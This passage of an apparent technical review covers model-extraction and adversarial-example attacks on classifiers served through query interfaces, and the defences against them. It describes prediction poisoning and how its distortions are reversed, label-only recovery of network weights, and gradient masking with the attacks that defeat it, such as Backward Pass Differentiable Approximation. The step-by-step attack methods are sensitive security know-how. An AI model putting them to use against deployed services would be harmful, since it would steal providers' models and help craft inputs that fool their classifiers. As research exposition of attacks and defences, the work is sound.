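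With 30,000 queries and no defence, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 80.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.4 per cent for Knockoff Nets trained on labels. On birds, the best version of the attack reached 44.4 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for the best earlier method. Adversarial examples made on the new copies also fooled the targets more often. When copy and target had the same architecture, 76.6 per cent of them fooled the CIFAR-10 target, compared with 57.9 per cent of those made on a Knockoff Nets copy.

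Wang and colleagues then enabled MAD and Adaptive Misinformation on the CIFAR-10 target. Since the attacker used only the labels, these defences could hinder the attack only by changing them. At stronger settings they did, which somewhat degraded the service.

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Service's accuracy | Knockoff Nets copy | Black-Box Dissector copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
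| MAD, budget 0.5 | 91.6% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| MAD, budget 0.8 | 89.5% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.7 | 89.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.9 | 85.1% | 55.0% | 74.4% |

In the last row, the defence lowered the accuracy of the provider's own predictions slightly more than it lowered the accuracy of the new attack's copy. Much of the attack's resistance came from step 5, without which the copy in that row reached only 61.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower figure to overfitting, because a copy that memorises its training labels also memorises the false ones.

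The paper concludes that both defences are "almost ineffective" against its method, but it tests this only on CIFAR-10. Ten-class models are the easiest to copy from labels, so the result may not carry over to a task like classifying bird species, where Adaptive Misinformation was much more effective in other tests.

### Undoing the distortion

An attacker can still use the probabilities if the defence alters them by a predictable rule. The reverse sigmoid, for example, gives confident and doubtful predictions almost the same top probability, but their other probabilities still differ. An attacker who can apply the same formula to many possible predictions can tabulate the results and look up the original prediction for a distorted one.

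D-DAE, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, learns this reversal from examples. *QUEEN* (2024) describes the attack as having two parts. A set of classifiers identifies which defence the provider is using, and a network converts the altered answers back into normal ones.

To train that network, the attacker needs pairs of clean and altered answers, which it can't get from the target. The attacker therefore trains small models on public data and applies the defence to their answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which uses D-DAE to test a watermarking scheme, puts this step at 20 small models and a million training examples for a three-layer recovery network.

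Tang and colleagues worked out what the best possible reversal would be. If the attacker wants the smallest average squared error, the best guess is the average of all clean answers that could have led to the returned one, weighted by how likely each was:

y* = E[ y | ỹ ]

They approximated this average with a lookup table of clean and altered answers and called the method the Partial Bayes Attack. They assumed the attacker could reproduce the defence exactly and repeat any query without limit. Adding fresh random noise to each answer doesn't help against such an attacker, who can repeat the query and average the noise away.

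The table shows the accuracy of copies made with 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries from targets that MAD protected.

| What the copy trained on | 256 objects | 200 birds | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities (no defence) | 83.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 87.3% |
| MAD's probabilities | 66.2% | 49.9% | 59.4% | 83.6% |
| Labels only | 72.5% | 49.1% | 55.5% | 83.5% |
| MAD's probabilities after D-DAE | 80.2% | 60.9% | 63.1% | 84.8% |
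| MAD's probabilities after Partial Bayes | 82.8% | 71.2% | 65.3% | 87.2% |

On the object classifier, MAD reduced the attacker's accuracy by 17 points, and D-DAE recovered 14 of them. On the bird task, D-DAE recovered about half the loss. The Partial Bayes Attack removed almost all of MAD's protection on all four tasks, and the reverse sigmoid was no better at defending against it.

The Partial Bayes figures are best read as a worst case for the provider. With hundreds of classes, the full table of possible answers is far too large to compute, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with samples from near the true clean answer, whose location a real attacker doesn't know.

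The results for Adaptive Misinformation suggest that this help was considerable. The defence's false answers reveal little about the clean ones, and D-DAE lowered the bird copy's accuracy from 52.1 to 39.1 per cent. Yet the Partial Bayes copy reached 71.6 per cent, slightly more than with no defence. Its information about the clean answers probably came from the sampling. The D-DAE figures are the better guide to what an attacker could achieve in practice.

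### Limiting what an answer can reveal

MAD and the reverse sigmoid fail here because different clean answers usually produce different altered ones. The defence that Tang and colleagues propose, ModelGuard-S, gives many different clean answers the same reply. For each class, it keeps an ordered list of stored answers that have that class on top. When a query arrives, the provider does the following:

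1. Compute the clean answer and open the list for its top class.
2. If no stored answer lies within the L1 budget ε, add the clean answer to the end of the list.
3. Return the first answer on the list that lies within ε.

Suppose ε is 0.4 and the first query gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The list is empty, so the provider stores this answer and returns it. The next query gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which is 0.2 away, so the customer receives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) again. A third query gives (0.99, 0.009, 0.001), which is 0.58 away, so it becomes the second entry.

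A fourth query gives (0.86, 0.09, 0.05). Both the first and second entries are within the budget, so the provider returns the first, even though the second is nearer. This rule keeps the replies consistent. If the provider always returned the nearest entry, the reply to a repeated query could change when a new entry joined the list, and the attacker would learn that the clean answer lay near the border between two entries. Tang and colleagues tested this on the object classifier by sending 50,000 queries twice to a nearest-entry version. In the second round, 2,335 replies changed, and averaging the two rounds cut the attacker's error on those from 0.300 to 0.193.

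Their argument that no cleverer reversal will succeed comes from information theory. For N queries and C classes, let h be the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the clean answers remain once the attacker has seen the replies. Whatever method produces the recovered answers, their expected squared error is at least

(NC / 2πe) · exp(2h / NC)

Raising h therefore raises the minimum error in reconstructing the clean probabilities for every attack of this kind, including ones that nobody has invented yet. But a copy trained on the replies may still perform well, since the replies always include the correct top class.

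Against ModelGuard-S with a budget of 1, the best attack reached 75.2 per cent on objects and 55.6 per cent on birds, compared with 75.8 and 53.3 per cent when the provider returned only labels. ModelGuard-S therefore limits the attacker to roughly what labels alone would give. On CIFAR-10 that is very little protection, because the best copy was still 85.4 per cent accurate.

The benefit goes to honest customers, who receive some information about confidence as well as a label. Tang and colleagues checked whether a customer could still use the top probability to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. Their score was the chance that a familiar picture ranks above an unfamiliar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and for labels alone. With budgets up to 0.75, the score stayed at 0.8 or higher. Searching the list also takes very little time, unlike MAD's calculation.

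The guarantee covers only attackers who learn about the model through its answers. Tang and colleagues explicitly assume that no side channel leaks other information, so their bound does not apply to extraction through timing attacks.

### Solving for the weights from labels alone

A copy trained on labels is only approximate, but for some networks an attacker can use labels to recover the weights themselves, up to changes that leave every label the same. The earlier attack on networks with one hidden layer needed logits because it looked for sudden changes in their slope. An attacker who sees only labels can't measure a slope but can find where the label changes. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) showed that the shape of these boundaries contains the same information.

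To see why, take two classes and let g(x) be the difference between their logits, so that the label changes where g(x) = 0. Near a given point, we can separate out one neuron in the first layer, with weights w and bias b:

g(x) = v·x + c·ReLU(w·x + b) + constant

Here v is everything else's contribution to the slope, and c is the neuron's influence on g. The boundary is flat and perpendicular to v where the neuron is off, and perpendicular to v + c·w where it is on. It therefore bends where the neuron switches, at w·x + b = 0.

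The attacker can find the direction perpendicular to each flat piece by probing for label changes around it. This gives the directions of v and v + c·w but not their lengths, so the attacker knows only that w lies in the plane they span. Another bend of the same neuron, in a region where v is different, gives a second plane that also contains w. In general the two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction of w.

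The full attack works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Find a point where the label changes and follow the boundary until it bends.
2. Collect many bends, work out which ones belong to the same neuron, and solve for its weights. They come out correct up to an unknown scale and an unknown sign.
3. Find the sign, which determines on which side of the bend the neuron is active.
4. Use the recovered layer to translate the remaining bends into inputs for the next layer, and repeat.

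The unknown scale doesn't matter, because the next layer can compensate for it. The sign was the main obstacle. An earlier label-only attack had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which limited it to networks with at most four neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Carlini and colleagues instead follow the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measure the distance until a neuron in a later layer switches. The distance tends to be shorter on the side where the neuron being tested is active, because an active neuron affects the later layers more strongly.

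They report extracting 935,370 parameters from a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. However, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the program that recovered the signs had white-box access in the experiments on trained models. It calculated the directions of the boundary from the weights and directly observed when neurons switched. A real attacker would have to estimate both from labels, and small errors could make the walk stray from the boundary.

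Ito and colleagues replaced the walk with a calculation on the bends that the attacker has already collected, so it needs no extra queries. The calculation recovered 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five of a digit classifier with 128 neurons per layer. They then ran the whole attack using only labels on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and believe they are the first to do so for deep networks of this type. The extracted networks gave the same label as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on the pictures of digits and clothes that the networks had learned to classify.

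The networks used in the demonstrations are therefore much smaller than the headline number suggests. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) adds black-box experiments on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, but it uses white-box access to estimate part of the running time for fully connected networks with 3,072 inputs.

Researchers also dispute whether the method scales to deep networks. Carlini and colleagues claim that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objects that some neurons are active for almost every input. The attack can't proceed without their weights, and the chance of finding an input where one of them switches between active and inactive falls exponentially with depth.

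The attacker must also know the architecture and be able to submit arbitrary numbers as input, and the model must compute with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files doesn't allow arbitrary numbers, because each colour in a pixel can take only 256 values.

Poisoning that preserves the top class has no effect on this attack, because it doesn't move the decision boundaries. A defence that changes labels, such as Adaptive Misinformation, might well disrupt it. The attack relies on tiny differences between artificial inputs, and Adaptive Misinformation would probably return wrong labels for many of those inputs.

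### A defence built into the weights

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to stop exact recovery by changing how the provider trains the model. The attacks assume that each neuron switches at its own place, so that the attacker can study one neuron at a time. Kurian and Aysu therefore make the neurons in a layer more alike by adding a penalty to the training loss:

loss = original loss + λ · (sum of squared differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer)

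A larger λ makes the neurons more similar but leaves the network less freedom to fit its data. Since the attacks proceed layer by layer, the provider can apply the penalty to only the first layer. The defence doesn't slow the finished model, because it adds no computation.

Kurian and Aysu illustrate the effect with two neurons that have identical weights and so always switch together. An attacker who crosses the switching point measures both at once. They say that this gives the wrong weights, but their own formula doesn't support them. With weights (a₁, a₂) for both neurons and influences c₁ and c₂ on the output, the attacker measures the ratio

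(c₁a₂ + c₂a₂) / (c₁a₁ + c₂a₁) = a₂ / a₁

which is correct. An attacker could also replace the two neurons with one and lose nothing. The defence has a better chance when the neurons are similar but not identical. Their switching points then lie so close together that the attacker has trouble separating them, and the measured jumps mix two slightly different sets of weights.

In the tests, the attack succeeded on unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours but failed on every protected network within the 48-hour limit. Protection changed the digit classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point and sometimes improved it. All the networks were small and fully connected, with at most about 100,000 parameters.

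The attack in these tests also used the model's numerical outputs, so the tests don't show how well the defence would work against the label-only methods. Kurian and Aysu concede that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security and only makes the search harder in practice. It wouldn't hinder Knockoff Nets or Black-Box Dissector, because they train on the model's answers regardless of which weights produced them.

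### When the answer is text

A language model is also a kind of classifier, whose classes are tokens (words and fragments of words). At each step, the model computes a probability distribution over all tokens and draws one. A service that returns only text therefore offers something close to label-only access, except that the drawn token isn't always the most likely one. An attacker can use this to approximate the distribution that the provider withholds by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each token is drawn.

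To poison text, a provider has to change the words that the customer reads. In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a way to do this called antidistillation sampling. Before sampling each token, it shifts the probabilities towards tokens that would make a student model trained on them worse at some chosen task. A proxy model stands in for the unknown student, much as MAD uses a surrogate.

The method targets the long chains of reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, which are valuable for training a student model. The provider can distort the reasoning to some extent, but paying customers still need the final answer to be correct. An attacker could presumably discard the reasoning and train on the final answers alone, but this would take more queries, as it does with classifiers.

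## How gradient masking hides the slope at class boundaries, and how it fails

Prediction poisoning mostly hinders people who try to copy a model. Someone who wants an adversarial example needs to know only the direction in which a small change to one input makes the correct class less likely. Gradient masking makes this direction hard to find.

### Estimating a slope from returned probabilities

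Let F(x) be the probability that the model returns for the correct class of an image x. An attacker can estimate its gradient by changing one number of the image at a time, as described earlier. A more accurate version of this method changes number j by a small step h in both directions:

∂F/∂xⱼ ≈ [F(x + h·eⱼ) − F(x − h·eⱼ)] / 2h

where eⱼ is 1 at position j and 0 everywhere else. This is called a finite difference, and it takes two queries per number. Inception v3, a common test network, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers, so a single gradient costs more than half a million queries.

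Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the numbers at once. They draw a random vector u, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and query the model at x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. After m such pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ uᵢ · [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]

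For small σ, the difference in brackets divided by 2σ is the slope of F along u. That slope equals u·g, where g is the true gradient, so each pair adds the vector u(u·g) to the average. These vectors average to g because the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose the image has only two numbers and the true gradient is (3, −1). The direction (1, 0.5) has slope 2.5 and contributes (2.5, 1.25), which has the wrong sign for the second number. The direction (0.5, −1) also has slope 2.5 and contributes (1.25, −2.5). The average is (1.875, −0.625), which is shorter than (3, −1) but points exactly the same way. The match is exact because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so they come close to the same result.

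The method is a version of natural evolution strategies, or NES, a technique for optimising functions without derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues derive the formula by replacing F(x) with the average of F over noisy copies of x. This average has a gradient even where F has none.

After each estimate, the attacker moves every number in the image up or down by a fixed step, depending on the sign of its estimated slope, and then limits each number's total change from the original to ε. In the tests on Inception v3, ε was 0.05, and each attack had to make the model return one particular wrong class, chosen at random.

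| What each query returned | Successful attacks | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the model returned probabilities, the median attack used fewer than one query for every 20 numbers in an image. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of at least $2.40 per thousand queries for a commercial image filter. At that rate, the median attack would cost about $28 with probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone.

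Every term in the NES formula contains the difference F(x + σu) − F(x − σu). If the model returns the same probability for both inputs in every pair, the gradient estimate is zero, however many queries the attacker makes.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known way to make that happen is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed as protection against adversarial examples. It uses a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature T:

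qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, which turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 10 the same logits give 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. A high temperature flattens the distribution but keeps the order of the classes.

The provider then trains the model in four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
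2. Run the training images through this network and record the class distributions. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same architecture on the same images at the same temperature, with the soft labels as its targets.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into service.

Unlike in ordinary distillation, both networks are the same size, because the provider wants resistance to attack and not a saving in computation.

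Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with their own attack, which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes them drastically. They allowed at most 112 changes per image and tried to make the model misclassify each of 100 images as each of the nine wrong classes. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Training | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
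| Distillation at T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence barely changed accuracy. At T = 20, the digit classifier fell from 99.51 to 99.05 per cent and the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 80.95 to 81.39 per cent.

The researchers explained the result by arguing that soft labels keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, so its output should vary less around each image. They also differentiated the softmax and found that, for fixed logits, every entry of the gradient shrinks as the temperature rises. Resetting the temperature to 1 doesn't change the weights, so they expected the low sensitivity to remain, but they called this an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

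Their measurements seemed to support this. Without distillation, the average gradient exceeded 0.001 on 4,763 of 10,000 test images. After distillation at T = 100, it exceeded 0.001 on only 172 images, and on 7,908 it was below 10⁻⁴⁰, practically zero in their 32-bit arithmetic.

### A worked example of saturation

The smoothness argument holds only for fixed logits, but training changes them. A network that has to produce confident answers at a high temperature can learn larger logits.

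Take two classes, A and B, and let d be the logit of A minus the logit of B. The softmax then reduces to

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where q is the probability of A. Suppose the training target for some image is 0.9. A network trained at T = 1 reaches it with d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. A network trained at T = 10 needs d = 10 · ln 9 ≈ 22.

Now reset the temperature to 1. The second network returns

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−22)) ≈ 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

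The slope of q with respect to d at temperature 1 is q(1 − q). For the ordinary network this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and for the distilled network it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The distilled network's d is ten times as large, so it presumably also changes about ten times as much when the image changes, but this offsets only a factor of ten of the difference in slope.

Rounding removes the remaining slope. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer stores q as exactly 1. It also stores q as 1 at x + σu and x − σu, so the NES estimate is zero in every direction.

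None of this moves the class boundary, because the label changes where d = 0, and multiplying d by ten doesn't change where that happens. The next table shows both networks along a straight path from the image to the boundary, assuming that d falls at a constant rate. This is roughly true of real networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, discussed below, the logit of the attacker's chosen class changed almost linearly between images and their adversarial versions.

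| Share of the way to the boundary | Ordinary network: q | Change in q over the next 1% | Distilled network: q | Change in q over the next 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.9999999997 | 0.00000000006 |
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.004 | 0.99998 | 0.000004 |
| 90% | 0.555 | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.05 |

(The changes are the absolute values of the slope at each point.) The distilled network is flat around the original image and ten times steeper than the ordinary network at the boundary. Anyone who measures gradients only at ordinary images will find the distilled network smoother, as Papernot and colleagues did, but its nearest adversarial example is just as close as the ordinary network's.

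In practice, distillation only approximately multiplies every logit by T. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of a digit classifier's logits summed to an average of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100, about 83 times as much. Papernot and colleagues' figures also fit this account. For the CIFAR-10 model distilled at T = 20, they report an average confidence of 81.06 per cent, with wrong answers counted as zero. Since the model was right on 81.39 per cent of images, its average confidence in its correct answers must have been about 99.6 per cent.

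How well saturation hides the slope depends on how many digits the provider returns. In the example, class B has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which a 32-bit number can hold. An attacker who receives it in full can take its logarithm, recover d ≈ 22 and measure the slope of d. At T = 100, d would be about 220 and the probability of B about 10⁻⁹⁵, which is too small for a 32-bit number and becomes zero. Rounding the returned probabilities to a few decimals also makes B's probability zero at lower temperatures.

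### Attackers who know the weights

Someone with white-box access can undo defensive distillation by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner did this and computed gradients from the result. In the worked example, the division turns 22 back into 2.2 and restores the slope to 0.09. Dividing by T doesn't change the order of the classes, so an image that fools the rescaled model also fools the real one.

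With this change and two smaller ones, the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used succeeded on 96.4 per cent of images against a digit classifier distilled at T = 100, up from 0.45 per cent for the original version. The new version altered 36 pixels on average, a little under 5 per cent of the image. Against an ordinary classifier, it succeeded on 86 per cent of images and altered an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

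Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), avoids the softmax altogether. To push an image towards a wrong class t, the attack minimises the size of the change plus a multiple of

f(x) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , 0 )

The second term is zero as soon as t has the highest logit. Because the formula uses logits, a saturated softmax can't flatten it. The paper gives three versions of the attack. One minimises the number of altered pixels, another the Euclidean length of the change, and the third the largest change to any one value. All three succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 image tried, with or without distillation.

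The paper concludes that distillation added "almost no value". On digits, the average change that the attacks needed was 12 to 25 per cent larger with distillation than without. The CIFAR-10 results support this less clearly, because the Euclidean length rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the largest change from 0.013 to 0.023. Distillation may have moved some boundaries outwards, or the attacks may have found less efficient solutions, but the attacks still succeeded on every image.

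Saturation doesn't explain one result. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel once by the same amount, still failed on distilled networks after the logits had shrunk back to normal size. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

### Attacks through the query interface

A remote customer can't divide the logits by T, but even without measuring running time, they can still attack the model using a substitute model or the labels it returns.

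Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in their work on the substitute-model attack described in the first section. A substitute trained on the target's labels has logits of ordinary size, so its gradients are usable even if the target's are not. Papernot and colleagues report that this attack evades defensive distillation.

They also tried the attack on models trained to withstand changes of up to a given size ε. With ε = 0.15, the defended model still misclassified up to 71.25 per cent of the examples made on the substitute. With ε = 0.3, the attack no longer worked. They concluded that resistance to very small changes only masks the gradient, but resistance to larger ones can stop the examples from transferring.

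*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) states this as a general rule. If a defence interferes with the search for adversarial examples but doesn't correct the model's wrong predictions, an attacker can use another model to find the inputs that cause them. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), which revises the defence, acknowledges that attackers can evade the original version because it relies on gradient masking.

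Transfer also has limits. Ilyas and colleagues note that it often fails when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) report in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that a model trained on adversarial examples from several other networks withstood nearly all the attacks in a public competition that year.

Brendel and colleagues therefore built an attack that needs neither a substitute nor probabilities. Their Boundary Attack starts far from the original image and works its way back:

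1. Start with an image that the model already puts in a different class from the original. Random noise will usually do.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the class is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the new image if the class is still wrong. Otherwise go back and try another random step.
5. Adjust the sideways step so that about half of these steps keep the wrong class. Stop when only vanishingly small steps towards the original still succeed.

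The attack uses only whether each image lies on the wrong side of the boundary, which saturation doesn't change. In the worked example, the label flips at d = 0 whether the original image had a d of 2.2 or 22. Brendel and colleagues list defensive distillation among the defences the attack breaks.

The Boundary Attack found images about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. On VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, its median squared change per value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The median was 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another gradient-based attack. On digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack did better, with 2.2 × 10⁻³ against the Boundary Attack's 3.6 × 10⁻³.

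The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues replaces the missing probability in the NES formula with a score computed from labels. It starts with an image of the class that the attacker wants the model to return. At each point, it sends many slightly noisy copies of the current image, and the score is how often the model still returns that class. This score changes gradually near the boundary, even though each label changes abruptly. Each estimate takes many queries, which helps explain the median of 2.7 million.

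An attacker who receives probabilities from a saturated model could combine the two approaches. Repeatedly halving the line between the original image and any misclassified one locates a boundary point to within a millionth of the line's length after 20 steps. The distilled model's probabilities respond more strongly to small changes there than an ordinary model's would, as the table above shows.

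### Hiding the probabilities instead

A provider can also stop an attacker from estimating gradients with finite differences by returning only labels. This differs from gradient masking because the model itself is unchanged and keeps its useful gradients, which anyone who obtains the weights can compute. Terminology in this area varies. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), a survey, uses "gradient hiding" for models that have no gradient, such as decision trees, and adds that attackers can easily get around this with a substitute model.

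A saturated model returns something close to (1, 0, 0) for almost every input, so a remote attacker learns little more than the label. Putting the model behind a label-only interface gives no further protection, because label-only attacks ignore the size of the logits.

Saturation also affects copying, although its inventors didn't design it for that. The student model can't learn how the original ranks the less likely classes, much as when it trains only on labels. Honest customers can no longer rely on the confidence values, since the model now appears certain even when it is wrong.

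### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Saturation is only one way to make a gradient unusable. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as resistant to white-box attacks, and none had a mathematical guarantee. They found that seven relied on gradients that were unusable by design, in one of three ways.

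**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The slope is either zero or undefined, because a tiny change in brightness usually changes none of these digits, and a digit that does change jumps between 0 and 1.

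To get past this, the researchers ran the model normally but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when working backwards to compute the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but still leads to an adversarial example after enough steps. On CIFAR-10, the new attack reduced a thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to zero, compared with 50 per cent under the defenders' own attack.

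**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that add randomness each time the model runs. One such defence randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros, and another randomly switches off neurons. A gradient from one run fits only that run's random choices, so it may not help on the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over several runs. Ten runs were enough to reduce the neuron-dropping defence to 0 per cent accuracy. Averaging also reduced the resizing defence to 0, although its designers had reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible".

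**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations before classifying. The chain rule multiplies one factor per step, so the product can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit. PixelDefend, for example, uses a second network to move each image towards something that looks more like its training data. When the researchers again used a simple approximation for the backward pass, PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9 per cent, from the 46 per cent its designers had reported.

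Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences and partly broke the last, Defense-GAN, which replaces each digit image with the nearest one that an image-generating network can produce. Their practical attack on Defense-GAN succeeded 45 per cent of the time.

These attacks assume that the attacker has the weights. For a remote attacker, the same defences mostly make the gradient estimates noisier. If the encoding has coarse steps, the attacker can use a larger σ in the NES formula to reach across them. The attacker needs more queries to average out random answers, as when a provider poisons the probabilities with fresh noise.

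Saturation can also appear without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines networks that classify marks on ballot papers. After ordinary training, these networks often returned exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the attack software computed gradients of zero. The researchers overcame this by using a loss based on logits.

### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Papernot and colleagues had seen no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowing that a model used defensive distillation, but Carlini and Wagner found one within a year. Athalye and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it with an adaptive attack, which is one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

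They also recommend counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the model with 50 per cent accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
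- Attacks without access to the weights work better than attacks with it.
- Attacks don't reach 100 per cent success even with unlimited changes to the image.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. In its designers' tests, a model that combined it with further training kept 80 per cent accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on adversarial examples made on another model. An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so the white-box attack must have been working badly.

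Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a model is sound. Athalye and colleagues said that the checks might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat them as sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that defences based on random noise can mask gradients and still pass the checks.

More direct checks replace the gradient with something else and compare the results. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) does this with SPSA, which, like NES, estimates the gradient from random changes to the whole input. The estimated gradients produced weaker attacks than the exact ones, as they should, for all but one type of model, in which the researchers diagnosed masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies a simpler test to a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Attacks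 that used random noise in place of the defence's gradient did about as well as attacks that used the gradient itself, which suggests that the gradient carried almost no information.

Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a response to calls for better testing. Two of the attacks follow gradients in many small steps. One of these uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio, which divides one difference between logits by another. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the logit scaling behind defensive distillation has no effect on it. The third attack searches for the nearest boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

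However, a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, lists gradient masking as an unresolved problem. In one recent case, researchers had computed the wrong gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The review finds no single test procedure that covers deterministic defences, random defences and newer kinds of system.

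### Adversarial training

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined did not rely on masking. Both were forms of adversarial training, in which the provider trains the model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. The version by Madry and colleagues looks for weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

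For each batch of training images, the provider uses many small gradient steps to search for the changes δ that raise the loss most. The provider then updates the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. In terms of the worked example, this moves the points where d = 0 further from the training images, whereas distillation multiplies d and leaves those points where they are.

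Athalye and colleagues could not push an adversarially trained model's accuracy below what Madry and colleagues had claimed. On CIFAR-10, the model kept 47 per cent accuracy when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary network was right on 95 per cent of unaltered images but on almost none under such an attack. A model that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding kept only 30 per cent accuracy, because the defenders had trained it against a weak attack.

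The other method, cascade adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples generated against an earlier network. The trained network kept about 15 per cent accuracy against changes half as large, roughly what its designers had claimed.

Adversarial training is still the standard approach. RobustBench, a public ranking, uses AutoAttack to test models on the same CIFAR-10 task. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in that ranking, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first.

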